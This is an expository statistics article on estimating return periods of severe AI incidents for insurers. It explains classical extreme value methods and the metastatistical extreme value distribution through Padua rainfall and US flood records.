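# Return Periods of Severe AI Incidents and Metastatistical Extreme Value Theory

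## Return periods and the difficulty of pooling unlike records

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest events in a record, such as the highest flood in a century or an insurer's costliest claim. Its best-known measure is the return period, which describes how rare an event of a given size is. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, the Dutch built and reinforced their sea defences in line with the theory's predictions (Matsinos, 2024, *Extreme-value Statistics*).

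Insurers and regulators of AI systems now face the same kind of question. They have a few years of incident reports from newspapers, courts, companies and volunteers, and they want to estimate the chance that next year brings an event worse than any on record. Loss data are scarce. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure autonomous AI agents, uses assumed loss sizes because systematic claim histories for such agents do not yet exist. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market whose answers, according to the survey, mostly reflected opinion rather than data. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Even these records use different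 units, because one harmful event may lead to no lawsuit or to several, and the sum a plaintiff demands is not the same as the damage done.

### What a return period means

The return period of a given severity is $T = 1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that an event at least that severe occurs in a given year. The return level for a given number of years is the severity whose return period is that long. Severity can be any single measure of size, such as millimetres of rain, dollars lost or people injured.

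Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. A block is the unit of time or exposure, usually one year, within which the analyst takes the largest event. Ordinary events are all the recorded independent events above a low threshold, and the extremes are the largest of these. The parent distribution is the severity distribution of a single ordinary event. A regime is a set of conditions under which events share one frequency and one severity distribution. One company's use of a chatbot for refund requests, under one reporting rule, might count as a regime, while teenagers' use of the same chatbot at home probably belongs to another.

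A 100-year event has a 1% chance of occurring in any one year. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in $n$ years, which *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) gives as the natural figure for a planning horizon, is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one 100-year event is 26% over a 30-year mortgage and about 63% over a century. More than a third of centuries would pass without one, and some would have several. In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) gives the example of the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years. In Earth Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, the hydrologist Richard Vogel complains that return periods give people a false sense of security, partly because people take the average gap between events to be a regular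 interval.

The reading of $T$ as an average waiting time also depends on conditions staying the same. If they change, as Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, explain, the expected wait depends on the year in which one starts counting. Writing $p_k$ for the probability in the $k$-th year from now, it is

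$$T = 1+\sum_{x=1}^{\infty}\prod_{k=1}^{x}(1-p_k).$$

Suppose the probability of an event is 1% in each of the next ten years and 2% every year after that. The expected wait from today is then about 55 years, although this year's probability alone would give 100 years. Counting from ten years from now, the expected wait is 50 years.

Engineers have a way around this. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026), a study of wind farms off the French coast, bases the design on the structure's chance of surviving its whole life. With a constant yearly failure rate of 1 in 100, that chance is 74% over 30 years. When the climate model gives a different probability for each year, the designer looks for the sea state that keeps the 30-year chance at 74%. An insurer who writes one-year policies needs only a probability for next year, though past years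 help estimate it only to the extent that next year resembles them.

Years of AI incident data resemble one another only weakly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents one index of incidents with frontier AI systems and another of their use. Its lead author works for a firm that insures AI agents. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350%, so the yearly count quadrupled over two years while incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, but a change anywhere near that size means the years can't be treated as draws from the same distribution. The choice of block also matters, because use was about twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2023.

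### The two classical methods

Matsinos gives a rough, model-free estimate in which the $i$-th smallest of $n$ yearly maxima has a return period of $(n+1)/(n+1-i)$ years. With five years of data, the largest event has an estimated return period of six years, and counting alone cannot estimate the size of rarer events. Estimating the 100-year level requires a formula for the tail, and classical theory offers two.

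The block-maxima method keeps the largest event in each year. If a year contains $n$ independent events from a parent distribution $F$, the chance that all of them stay below $x$ is $F(x)^n$. As $n$ grows, this probability, suitably rescaled, can settle on only one family of curves, the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV):

$$G(x)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

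Here $\mu$ sets the curve's position, $\sigma$ sets its spread, and $\xi$, the tail index, sets how slowly the probability of larger events falls. The expression holds where the bracket is positive, and the case $\xi=0$ is the limit as $\xi\to 0$. Setting $G(x)=1-1/T$ and solving for $x$ gives the $T$-year return level.

The threshold method keeps every event above a high level $u$ and models the excess $y=x-u$. For a high enough threshold, the excesses approach the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

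$$H(y)=1-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The tail index is the same as in the GEV, but this $\sigma$ is a different scale. If $\lambda_u$ events a year exceed the threshold $u$, then $\lambda_x=\lambda_u[1-H(x-u)]$ events a year exceed the higher level $x$. When the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that arrive independently at a steady rate, the return period of $x$ is $1/(1-e^{-\lambda_x})$ years. For rare events, this is within about half a year of $1/\lambda_x$.

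Extrapolating beyond the largest observation relies on a property that Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, call threshold stability. If excesses over $u$ follow a GPD, excesses over any higher threshold follow one too, with the same tail index $\xi$ and a scale that changes in a known way. An analyst can therefore estimate $\xi$ from the observed excesses and use it for events more severe than any observed. The results depend heavily on $\xi$. A negative value means that severity has an upper limit, zero means a light tail such as the exponential, and a positive value means a heavy one. Far out in a power-law tail the exponent is $1/\xi$, so an event ten times as severe is a hundred times rarer if $\xi=0.5$ and only ten times rarer if $\xi=1$. These two values are hard to distinguish from a handful of large events, but they imply very different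 premiums.

Matsinos notes that both methods assume the measurements are independent and all come from one distribution. The GEV also needs either many events in each block or Poisson arrivals over a high threshold, and the GPD needs a high threshold. Marani and Zorzetto (2019), in *Doubly stochastic distributions of extreme events*, point out that convergence to the limiting distribution is particularly slow for some common parent distributions, so a few dozen events a year may be far too few. Bunched counts, with many events in some years and few in others, also violate the Poisson assumption. This seems less of a concern here, since Dell'Aira and colleagues find that bunching changes the return periods of frequent events but hardly affects those of rare ones.

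Both methods also discard most of the data. In a ten-year record with 100 ordinary events per year, block maxima keeps ten of the thousand events. It drops the second-worst event of a bad year even if that event exceeds the worst of every other year. A threshold that admits the top 5% keeps fifty. For AI, the usable record may be five years long, in which case block maxima leaves five numbers from which to estimate three parameters. Estimates can be imprecise even for rivers with gauges. For the 1% flood on the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS gives a 90% range from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second.

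### Why merging unlike records is risky

The obvious remedy for a short record is to add other records to it. This puts both of the basic assumptions under strain.

AI incidents are less independent because many AI products run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) analyzes the failure of a shared model and concludes that the independence of losses "fails sharply", because every insurer whose clients use the model faces claims at the same time. Ten reports from ten companies may therefore describe one event. Hydrologists decluster linked observations by merging or dropping them until the rest can be treated as independent. There is no settled rule for which AI incidents to merge. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list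 as unsolved whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model used in many deployments.

The assumption of a single distribution is just as weak. Allen groups a loss of 812 Canadian dollars from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. Allen attributes all four to one failure mode, a system that confidently generates false content. That description fits the chatbot and perhaps the defamation claim. In the Arup case, however, the criminals wanted the content to be false, and the copyright settlement had a different cause. A curve fitted to these four losses would have a very heavy tail, but it would not describe a process that anyone could insure.

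An invented example shows how the error arises. Suppose a pooled record averages 98 chatbot complaints and two autonomous-agent failures a year. Each complaint has a probability $e^{-x}$ of exceeding severity $x$, and each agent failure has a probability $1/x$ (for $x$ above 1), so complaints have a light tail and agent failures a very heavy one. The true 100-year level is about 200, almost entirely because of agent failures. Yet the most severe incident of the year is a complaint in about two years out of three. In roughly one five-year record out of eight, all five yearly maxima are complaints, and a light-tailed curve fitted to them would put the 100-year level at 9 or 10.

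The threshold method has the same problem. Complaints still make up about 60% of events above a severity of 5, so the fitted tail index mixes the two kinds of event and describes neither. Raising the threshold to 20 removes nearly all the complaints but leaves an average of only half an event in five years of data.

If the analyst knows which event came from which process, there is a sound way to proceed. Dell'Aira and colleagues fit each population by itself and multiply the probabilities that neither exceeds the level in a given year, which gives

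$$\frac{1}{T}=\frac{1}{T_1}+\frac{1}{T_2}-\frac{1}{T_1T_2}.$$

If agent failures of a given severity have a return period of 50 years and complaints of that severity have one of 200 years, the return period for events of either kind is about 40 years. But fitting each kind separately splits an already short record, so each fit has less data. It also assumes that the events have been sorted correctly and that the two processes are independent.

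According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), some insurers with sparse or unreliable data replace loss statistics with causal models of how a loss could occur, mostly for catastrophic risks. The paper describes such efforts as inherently speculative.

### A proposed answer, so far untried on AI incidents

Marani and Ignaccolo introduced the metastatistical extreme value distribution (MEV) for rainfall in 2015. The method fits a parent distribution to the ordinary events in each block, uses it to calculate the distribution of that block's largest event, and averages the results over the blocks. It therefore uses nearly all the data, does not assume infinitely many events per block, and lets both the number of events and their parent distribution vary from year to year.

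One preprint search and two web searches in December 2026 found no published application of MEV to AI incidents. This is not surprising, since Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as nascent and leave open which forecasting methods from other safety-critical fields would apply to AI.

Studies using classical extreme value theory have come somewhat closer. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the GPD in automated software testing to estimate the worst discrepancy that further test runs would expose. Perrier (2025) explores, in theory and without incident data, how the chance that an AI system crosses a critical threshold relates to the tail of the resulting losses.

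*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that groups about 265,000 news reports into incidents, comes closest to a tail fit on real AI incidents. Some 30% of the incidents have a single report and a few have very many, and the upper tail of the number of reports per incident approximately follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. If that exponent describes the density, as is usual, the tail index is about 0.65, which is heavy. But an insurer cannot use this fit to estimate a return level for harm, because a chatbot's embarrassing answer can get a week of news coverage while a costly failure inside a bank may never be reported.

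## Daily rainfall at Padua: how the metastatistical method works

In 1725 the mathematician Giovanni Poleni began measuring rainfall on the roof of his house in Padua, in north-eastern Italy, with a gauge that followed the Royal Society's instructions. Others have continued the measurements near the same spot to the present day. For *Long-term Oscillations in Rainfall Extremes in a 268-year Daily Time Series* (2015), Marani and Zanetti photographed and digitized the old registers and obtained 268 complete years of daily totals up to 2006, to their knowledge the longest record of its kind. A preprint, *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (Ignaccolo and Marani, 2012), used this record to develop the MEV method, and *A metastatistical approach to rainfall extremes* (Marani and Ignaccolo, 2015) presented the method in a journal.

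The record has flaws, including fourteen missing years. After Poleni, the gauge moved to the city's astronomical observatory, 25 m above the ground, and from 1838 the observers used the observatory's entire 27.5 m² roof as a funnel. The roof held back some water, so the figures for light rain from those years are probably too low, although Marani and Zanetti doubt that this affected the heaviest days. They saw no sharp jumps in the yearly totals or in the number of wet days when the instruments changed, but they checked this mostly by eye.

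Such a long record shows how unstable classical estimates can be. Marani and Zanetti fitted a GEV to the yearly maxima in each 30-year window of the record, moving the window forward one year at a time. The estimated 100-year daily rainfall ranged from less than 70 mm to more than 200 mm, and changed by up to 100% within a few years. They attribute these swings to climate cycles of 17 to 172 years and find a link to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a shifting pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland. But each window has only 30 maxima to fit three parameters, so some of the movement must be fitting error. Separating this error from the effect of climate requires a method that extracts more information from each year.

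### From one wet day to the wettest day of the year

For daily rainfall, the ordinary events are the wet days. If a year has $n$ wet days and their rainfall amounts are independent draws from one parent distribution $F(x;\theta)$ with parameters $\theta$, the largest amount is at most $x$ with probability $F(x;\theta)^n$, as for any block maximum.

At this point classical theory takes the limit as $n$ goes to infinity, but Ignaccolo and Marani keep the actual number of wet days. At Padua that number is most often about 100 a year, with a second peak near 120. They note that for some parent distributions even a million events may be too few for the limiting curve to apply.

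The years also differ from one another. Year $j$ of the record has its own number of wet days $n_j$ and its own parameters $\theta_j$, and nobody knows in advance which values next year will bring. The probability that next year's maximum stays at or below $x$ is therefore an average over all the kinds of year that could occur:

$$\zeta(x)=\sum_{n}\int F(x;\theta)^{n}\,g(n,\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Here $g(n,\theta)$ is the joint probability distribution of the number of events and the parameters. Statisticians call a model of this sort doubly stochastic, because chance decides first what kind of year it is and then how much rain falls on each wet day. In practice no one has a formula for $g$. Marani and Ignaccolo use the $S$ years on record as a sample from it, which turns the integral into a plain average:

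$$\zeta(x)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}F(x;\theta_j)^{n_j}.$$

The return period of $x$ is then $1/[1-\zeta(x)]$ years.

According to Marani and Zorzetto, this derivation requires the rainfall amounts within a year to be independent and share one distribution. It does not restrict the timing of wet days, so they may cluster, and their yearly number may follow any distribution. Unlike with the GEV, the analyst must choose a form for $F$, and a bad choice directly distorts the return levels.

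For daily rain, Marani and Ignaccolo chose the Weibull distribution,

$$F(x)=1-e^{-(x/C)^w}.$$

The scale $C$, in millimetres, sets the general size of the amounts, and the shape $w$ controls the tail. With $w=1$ the distribution is exponential. Smaller values of $w$ give a heavier tail, but still a lighter one than any power law. Zorzetto (2015), in *On the use of Metastatistics in extreme rainfall analysis*, a master's thesis from Padua, recounts a physical argument for the Weibull distribution by the atmospheric scientists Wilson and Toumi. The rain from a storm is roughly the product of the mass of rising air, the moisture in that air and the share of the moisture that falls out. If each factor, averaged over the storm, is approximately normally distributed, the product has a Weibull tail with $w=2/3$. Fits to heavy rain at stations around the world gave a mean $w$ of 0.66, close to the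 predicted value.

The same thesis, however, cites a 2013 comparison by Papalexiou and colleagues in which the generalized Pareto and lognormal distributions fitted the largest daily amounts better than the Weibull did. Both have heavier tails, so the Weibull could underestimate rainfall at very long return periods.

### Two climates in one record

An invented example shows the effect of the averaging. Every year has 100 wet days and $w=0.82$, but $C$ is 7.3 mm in half of the years and 9 mm in the other half. The question is how often more than 120 mm of rain falls in a single day.

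| Calculation | Yearly probability of exceeding 120 mm | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| Years with $C=7.3$ mm only | 0.49% | 206 years |
| Years with $C=9$ mm only | 2.30% | 43 years |
| Average of the two yearly probabilities (MEV) | 1.39% | 72 years |
| One curve with the average scale, $C=8.15$ mm | 1.14% | 88 years |

The correct return period is 72 years, because a randomly chosen year is equally likely to be of either kind. Averaging $C$ first gives 88 years, which is the return period in a climate where every year has a scale of 8.15 mm, but no year in the example has that scale.

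The order matters because the probability of an extreme rises faster and faster as $C$ grows. Raising $C$ from 8.15 mm to the rainier years' 9 mm adds 1.16 percentage points to the yearly probability, while lowering it by the same amount to the drier years' 7.3 mm subtracts only 0.65. The average of the probabilities is therefore higher than the probability at the average $C$ (Jensen's inequality). About 83% of the years with a day above 120 mm are years with the larger scale.

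Averaging the two return periods would also be wrong. It gives 125 years, which is too long because the long waits in the drier years dominate the sum. The correct return period is the reciprocal of the average probability across the equally likely years.

The order makes little difference for moderate rain. A 50 mm day has a return period of about a year and a half either way. The error grows with severity. For a 160 mm day, the correct return period, from the MEV average, is about 700 years, but the averaged scale gives about 975. The error looks smaller in return levels, since the 100-year rainfall is 126 mm by the MEV average and 122 mm from the averaged scale.

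Variation in the number of events has almost no effect on its own. For a rare amount, $F^n$ is very close to $1-n(1-F)$, which is linear in $n$, so a varying $n$ can be replaced by its mean. If $C$ were always 7.3 mm and the years alternated between 80 and 120 wet days, the return period of 120 mm would still be 206 years. Variation in $n$ matters when it is correlated with variation in $C$. If the years with the larger scale have 120 wet days and the others have 80, the return period falls from 72 to about 64 years. With the pairing reversed, it rises to about 82. This is why the integral contains a joint distribution of $n$ and $\theta$. The sample average accounts for the correlation because it keeps each $n_j$ with the $\theta_j$ of its own year.

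### Fitting a curve to each year

Miniussi's doctoral thesis, *The Metastatistical Extreme Value Distribution for Rainfall and Flood Frequency Analysis*, supervised by Marani, describes the procedure in detail. The analyst first counts the days in year $j$ with at least 1 mm of rain, the World Meteorological Organization's definition of a wet day, to get $n_j$. The analyst then estimates $C_j$ and $w_j$ from that year's amounts alone.

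For this step Miniussi uses probability-weighted moments, which have less bias than the alternatives in small samples and react less to outliers. With a Weibull curve the arithmetic is short. Let $a_0$ be the mean rainfall on the year's wet days. Let $a_1$ be the same mean after multiplying each day's rain by the fraction of the other wet days that were wetter. Then

$$w_j=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln\left(a_0/2a_1\right)},\qquad C_j=\frac{a_0}{\Gamma(1+1/w_j)},$$

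where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A year with $a_0=8.13$ mm and $a_1=1.75$ mm has $w=0.82$ and $C=7.3$ mm, the drier of the two climates in the example.

Once every year has its three numbers, the analyst raises each year's curve to the power $n_j$ and averages the results. The 100-year rainfall is the $x$ at which this average equals 0.99. No formula gives $x$ directly, so a computer searches for it.

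The 2012 preprint differed in replacing $F^n$ with $\exp[-n(1-F)]$, a very close approximation for large amounts, and in fitting the Weibull only to days with more than 10 mm of rain. Leaving out lighter days keeps drizzle from affecting the tail, but it leaves few points in each year. Ignaccolo and Marani report that maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a distribution, sometimes failed on so little data, and they used least squares instead.

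### Tests on simulated and on real rain

The first evidence for the method came from simulated rain, for which the correct answer is known. Ignaccolo and Marani generated 50-year series with 100 wet days per year, using Weibull parameters from Padua. The parameters stayed constant in one experiment, changed every five years in another, and changed every two years in a third. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared the median estimate with the frequencies in ten million simulated yearly maxima.

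The MEV median matched the true curve in all three experiments. The GEV overestimated the rainfall for a given return period, and the Gumbel distribution (the GEV with its tail index fixed at zero) underestimated it. Both errors appeared even when the parameters were constant. In that case there were no differences between years to average over, so the MEV's advantage came from dropping the assumption of infinitely many events and from using every wet day.

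Marani and Ignaccolo ran a larger set of simulations for the 2015 article. *Non-asymptotic distributions of water extremes* (Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby, 2025) describes the basic case, which again had 50 years with 100 wet days each, $C=7.3$ mm and $w=0.82$. Another case drew the number of wet days at random between 21 and 50, and a third varied it from 10 to 200. The MEV estimates agreed very well with the true values in the simulations. The bias of the GEV and Gumbel estimates shrank only slightly as the number of wet days rose, and it persisted when both the number of events and their intensities varied at random. The root-mean-square error, which counts scatter as well as bias, was also larger for GEV and Gumbel than for MEV.

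The size of the GEV's error is less certain. The article's text, as Serinaldi and colleagues quote it, puts the overestimate at 5% for the 100-year rainfall and at least 30% for the 1,000-year rainfall, while its figure shows roughly zero and 10%. Serinaldi and colleagues have also re-run some of these simulations and dispute the comparison itself. Schmith, Arnbjerg-Nielsen and Christiansen (2025), in *The Risk of Negatively Biased and Overconfident Return Level Estimates*, point to a simpler reason for caution, which is that the method fitted a Weibull distribution to simulated rain that came from a Weibull distribution. An analyst with real data can't be sure of picking the right form.

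Real rain is therefore a harder test. *On the emergence of rainfall extremes from ordinary events* (Zorzetto, Botter and Marani, 2016) compared the methods on daily records from 37 stations in a wide range of climates. The records, which Miniussi later reused, averaged 135 years. Miniussi reports that MEV's estimation error was on average about 50% lower than the GEV's when the return period was much longer than the record used for the fit. MEV's remaining error, also by Miniussi's account, was around 20% even with short records.

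Tests of this kind work by hiding part of a long record. Miniussi's version runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the years at random, keeping all the days of a year together. This removes trends but preserves the differences between years.
2. Fit each method to $S$ of the years, with $S$ set to 5, 10, 20 or 30.
3. Rank the yearly maxima in the remaining $L$ years. The largest has an estimated return period of $L+1$ years.
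4. Compare each method's estimate with the observed value at the same return period, and record the relative error.
5. Repeat 1,000 times.

Zorzetto's master's thesis, a forerunner of the 2016 article, used a stricter shuffle on 15 stations. That shuffle scattered individual wet days across the whole record and kept only the number of wet days in each year. This removes any real difference between years, so the test isolates the benefit of using all the data. Miniussi's shuffle keeps those differences, so it also tests whether averaging over them helps.

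MEV helps most at return periods longer than the record, because the uncertainty of a GEV fitted to a few yearly maxima grows quickly there. It helps much less at shorter return periods, where an analyst can read the answer from the ranked maxima without fitting a curve.

Taking ten years from a 135-year record leaves 125 for checking, so these tests cover return periods only up to about 126 years. "Much longer than the record" therefore means roughly ten times a ten-year sample. The evidence for the 1,000-year rainfall comes only from simulations. At the longest return period, the observed value is the wettest day in the test years, which is a matter of luck. This adds scatter to the measured errors of both methods, so the halving may understate MEV's advantage at the return periods tested.

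### How many years to fit together

An analyst could fit one Weibull curve to every two, five or ten years of data and keep the yearly counts as they are, because the derivation does not require a separate fit for each year. A shorter window captures more of the real differences between years, but each fit uses fewer events and is less precise.

Averaging over imprecise fits makes rare events look more frequent than they are. In the two-climate example, suppose that every year really has a scale of 8.15 mm and that the fitted values of 7.3 and 9 mm reflect only sampling error. The true return period of 120 mm is then 88 years, but averaging the yearly probabilities gives 72. Averaging corrects the estimate when the years really differ, but here it introduces an error. Sampling errors of this size in $C$ are ordinary, since by the standard large-sample formula 100 wet days determine it only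 to within about 13%, or roughly 1 mm here.

Ignaccolo and Marani noticed this effect at Padua. As they shortened the window from ten years to one, the estimated rainfall for a given return period rose. They attribute this to the same asymmetry. The errors in $C$ and $w$ fall about equally on both sides, but those that make the tail heavier affect the maxima more. For 1841–1920, they judged one-year and two-year windows too noisy and preferred five-year windows.

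Miniussi systematically compared window lengths on the 37 records and found that one year was best at most stations, including Padua. This result probably differs from the 2012 preprint's because Miniussi fitted every day with at least 1 mm of rain, while the preprint used only days above 10 mm. *Estimation of Daily Rainfall Extremes Through the Metastatistical Extreme Value Distribution* (Miniussi and Marani, 2020) is a journal version of the study.

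The main exceptions were dry places. Mesa, Arizona, averages 23 wet days a year, and a longer window clearly reduced the error there. Longer windows also reduced the error at three mountain stations, all above 1,500 m, although they have many wet days. Miniussi suggests that the terrain or the mixture of rain and snow might be responsible. The improvement was negligible at several other exceptions.

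Miniussi also generated artificial records to separate the effect of the number of events from that of variability between years. One set used the yearly Weibull fits from Mesa, where the standard deviation of $w$ from year to year was 0.16, and another used those from Zürich, where it was 0.06. With the more variable Mesa parameters, one-year windows became best at fairly low numbers of wet days. With the Zürich parameters, longer windows were sometimes slightly better even when there were many wet days. Below about 20 to 25 events a year, long windows were better in both sets. A third experiment started from Munich's record. When Miniussi quadrupled the variance of $w$, one-year windows did best. When she cut it to a quarter, ten-year windows did best, and two-year windows did almost as well.

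With 23 wet days a year, Mesa's yearly estimates of $w$ have a sampling error of about 0.13 to 0.16 when $w$ is between 0.8 and 1, enough to account for nearly all the variation between the yearly fits. The artificial climate includes all of that variation as if it were real, so it probably varies more from year to year than Arizona's. This would explain why short windows work best on the artificial Mesa records while a longer window works best on the real one. It still seems true in general that short windows help when the years truly differ and each has enough events to show it. But a record with a dozen incidents a year would fall below Miniussi's threshold, and its yearly fits would mostly reflect sampling error.

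Going to the opposite extreme also has a cost. The simplified MEV (SMEV), which Marra and colleagues proposed in 2019, fits one parent distribution to all the years together and uses the mean number of events:

$$\zeta(x)\approx F(x;\theta)^{\bar n}.$$

On the 37 records, SMEV generally had a larger error than the yearly version at return periods much longer than the calibration sample. Lengthening that sample from 10 to 30 years reduced the error of the yearly version but did not reliably reduce that of SMEV, because a single curve then had to fit more years that differed from one another. Miniussi traced the difference to the parameters. Replacing each $n_j$ by the mean had a negligible effect, as the straight-line approximation predicts. SMEV remains useful in dry climates and where a year mixes types of event that the analyst has to fit separately, such as hurricanes and ordinary storms.

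### What the method finds in the Padua record

Because MEV works on short windows, Miniussi could use it to re-examine how much Padua's extremes have really changed. In ten-year windows moving through the record, the MEV estimate of the 100-year rainfall varied smoothly between about 75 and 150 mm. The GEV estimate jumped abruptly, because the curve is fitted to only ten annual maxima and one or two unusual values entering or leaving the window can move it. The swings in the GEV estimate were as large as the whole difference between the mid-18th century and today, while those in the MEV estimate were small enough for the long-term change to be visible. Part of the instability that Marani and Zanetti found therefore looks like fitting error, but a real change remains.

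Ignaccolo and Marani had looked for such changes in another way. They took one stretch of the record at a time, fitted a single Weibull to it and simulated 1,000 series with constant parameters. If the real MEV estimates fell within the middle 90% of the simulated ones, they treated the stretch as uniform. The periods 1725–1764, 1768–1807, 1841–1880 and 1887–2006 passed. The period 1841–1920 failed with five-year and ten-year windows but passed with one-year windows, and they suspect noise in the one-year fits hid the difference.

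The estimates differ from period to period. The 100-year rainfall ranges from 90 to 120 mm. The 1,000-year rainfall is about 110 mm when estimated from 1841–1880 and about 160 mm when estimated from 1887–2006. An engineer in 1880 who relied on the previous forty years would have designed for far too little rain. A better averaging formula would not have helped, because the data did not yet include years like the later ones.

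The sample average gives each recorded year the weight $1/S$, which is right only if the mixture of years stays the same in the future. In the two-climate example, if the years with the larger scale made up four-fifths of the total, the return period of 120 mm would drop from 72 to about 52 years, with no change in either climate. Ignaccolo and Marani suggest working out how $C$ and $w$ depend on climate variables that models can predict more reliably than daily rain, and using predictions of those variables to build $g$ for future years.

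## Floods and tropical cyclones in the United States: separating known regimes

At Padua, the analyst knows only that some years were rainier than others, but American weather records often also show what caused each event. Analysts can use a hurricane's track to date its rain to within a day or so, and an index of Pacific sea temperatures to classify each month as El Niño, La Niña or neither. MEV can use these labels, but the right formula depends on whether the regimes alternate from year to year or occur within the same year.

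### Averaging between years, multiplying within them

If every year belongs wholly to one regime, the yearly average used at Padua is already correct. When regime $k$ holds in a share $\pi_k$ of the years and brings $n_k$ events in each of them, that average becomes

$$\zeta(x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,F_k(x)^{n_k}.$$

If several regimes act in the same year, the year's largest event stays at or below $x$ only if the largest event of every regime does. The probabilities therefore multiply within the year, and the averaging over the $S$ years on record comes afterwards:

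$$\zeta(x)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\prod_{k}F_k(x;\theta_{jk})^{n_{jk}}.$$

Here $n_{jk}$ is the number of events of regime $k$ in year $j$, and $\theta_{jk}$ are the parameters of their severity distribution. If regimes never occur in the same year, applying the product with their full yearly counts would count all of them every year and overstate how often extremes occur.

Besides independence, Dell'Aira and colleagues require each event to come from only one process. A flood from rain falling on melting snow has two causes, so it needs its own category. The formula averages over years last, so independence has to hold only within a year. Two regimes may still tend to have bad years together, and the formula reflects this as long as each count stays matched to its year. Averaging each regime over the years before multiplying would lose that link.

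Splitting the events by type leaves few of each type in any one year. SMEV avoids this difficulty because it does not fit each year separately. With one curve and one mean yearly count $\bar n_k$ per type, its formula becomes

$$\zeta(x)\approx\prod_k F_k(x;\theta_k)^{\bar n_k}.$$

Marra, Zoccatelli and colleagues (2019), in *A simplified MEV formulation to model extremes*, devised the formula for daily rain in the eastern Mediterranean. They separated Mediterranean lows from all other weather systems, chiefly troughs that extend north from the Red Sea, and fitted a Weibull distribution to each class. The resulting return levels agreed with GEV estimates that pool data from a whole region, and were generally less uncertain. An analyst can also calculate the effect of one type of weather becoming more common or more intense by changing only $\bar n_k$ or $\theta_k$, as Marra and colleagues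 did to project future extremes.

### Floods and El Niño

The largest test of MEV, reported in *Metastatistical Extreme Value Distribution applied to floods across the continental United States* (Miniussi, Marani and Villarini, 2020), used daily mean flows from 5,311 USGS river gauges. Miniussi's thesis, which describes the work more fully, gives the record lengths as 31 to 101 years, all between 1916 and 2017. She excluded gauges with a significant trend, so the results apply to rivers whose behaviour was fairly stable.

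A river stays high for days after a storm, so successive daily flows are not separate events. Miniussi kept only the largest peak within a window of ten days plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the drainage area. She also dropped the smaller of two neighbouring peaks unless the flow between them fell below 75% of the smaller peak. This left an average of 3 to 31 floods a year, depending on the gauge. She also tried treating each spell above the 75th percentile of flow as one flood. Under that rule, 4,249 gauges had ten floods a year or fewer, compared with 1,243 under the first. She rejected it because the counts no longer reflected the differences between climates. The choice of declustering rule can therefore determine whether a record has enough events for the method.

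Even under the better rule, most gauges had too few floods per year to fit each year separately. Miniussi therefore fitted the parent distribution to five-year windows or to the whole calibration sample, but still used each year's own flood count. The gamma distribution, whose tail is close to exponential, fit the ordinary floods better than the Weibull and the generalized Pareto at 71% of gauges.

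Miniussi and colleagues found that MEV estimated large floods more accurately than the GEV at about 76% of the gauges, and more accurately than the log-Pearson type III distribution, the standard choice in American flood studies, at about 86%. According to the thesis, with ten years of data for fitting, the MEV error was about 30% lower than the GEV error at return periods many times longer than the sample. The MEV error levelled off at roughly 32% of the true flow, while the GEV error kept growing.

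These percentages are probably a little generous to MEV, because at each gauge Miniussi compared a single version of the GEV with whichever version of MEV had scored best on the test data. At gauges with more than 17 floods a year, MEV had the smaller error at every return period longer than the sample. At gauges with fewer than ten, it had the smaller error only at return periods much longer than the sample. The GEV was generally more accurate in the Rocky Mountains and southern California, where floods are few and many records are short.

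The El Niño and La Niña labels contributed much less than the method did. El Niño and La Niña are warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific that shift rainfall across North America. They can begin or end in the middle of a year, so the study used the product formula. Miniussi first tested whether a river's ordinary floods differed in size between El Niño, La Niña and neutral phases, and found no detectable difference at 3,718 gauges, 70% of the total. All three phases differed at 883 gauges, and two groups could be told apart at the remaining 13%. Chance alone would produce a difference at no more than about 265 gauges, so El Niño does affect floods on many rivers.

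Yet at the gauges with a detectable difference, separate curves for the phases seldom improved the estimates of extreme floods. The split version scored best about as often as the single version, and in most cases their scores were the same. The split helped only along the eastern and south-eastern coasts, where El Niño is known to have a stronger effect. Miniussi suggests either that the uncertainty in any estimate of extremes hides the effect or that a single phase dominates the tail. Part of the explanation may be that the differences were detected with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions and is most sensitive near the middle. It may have picked up differences in common small floods that don't extend to the rare large ones.

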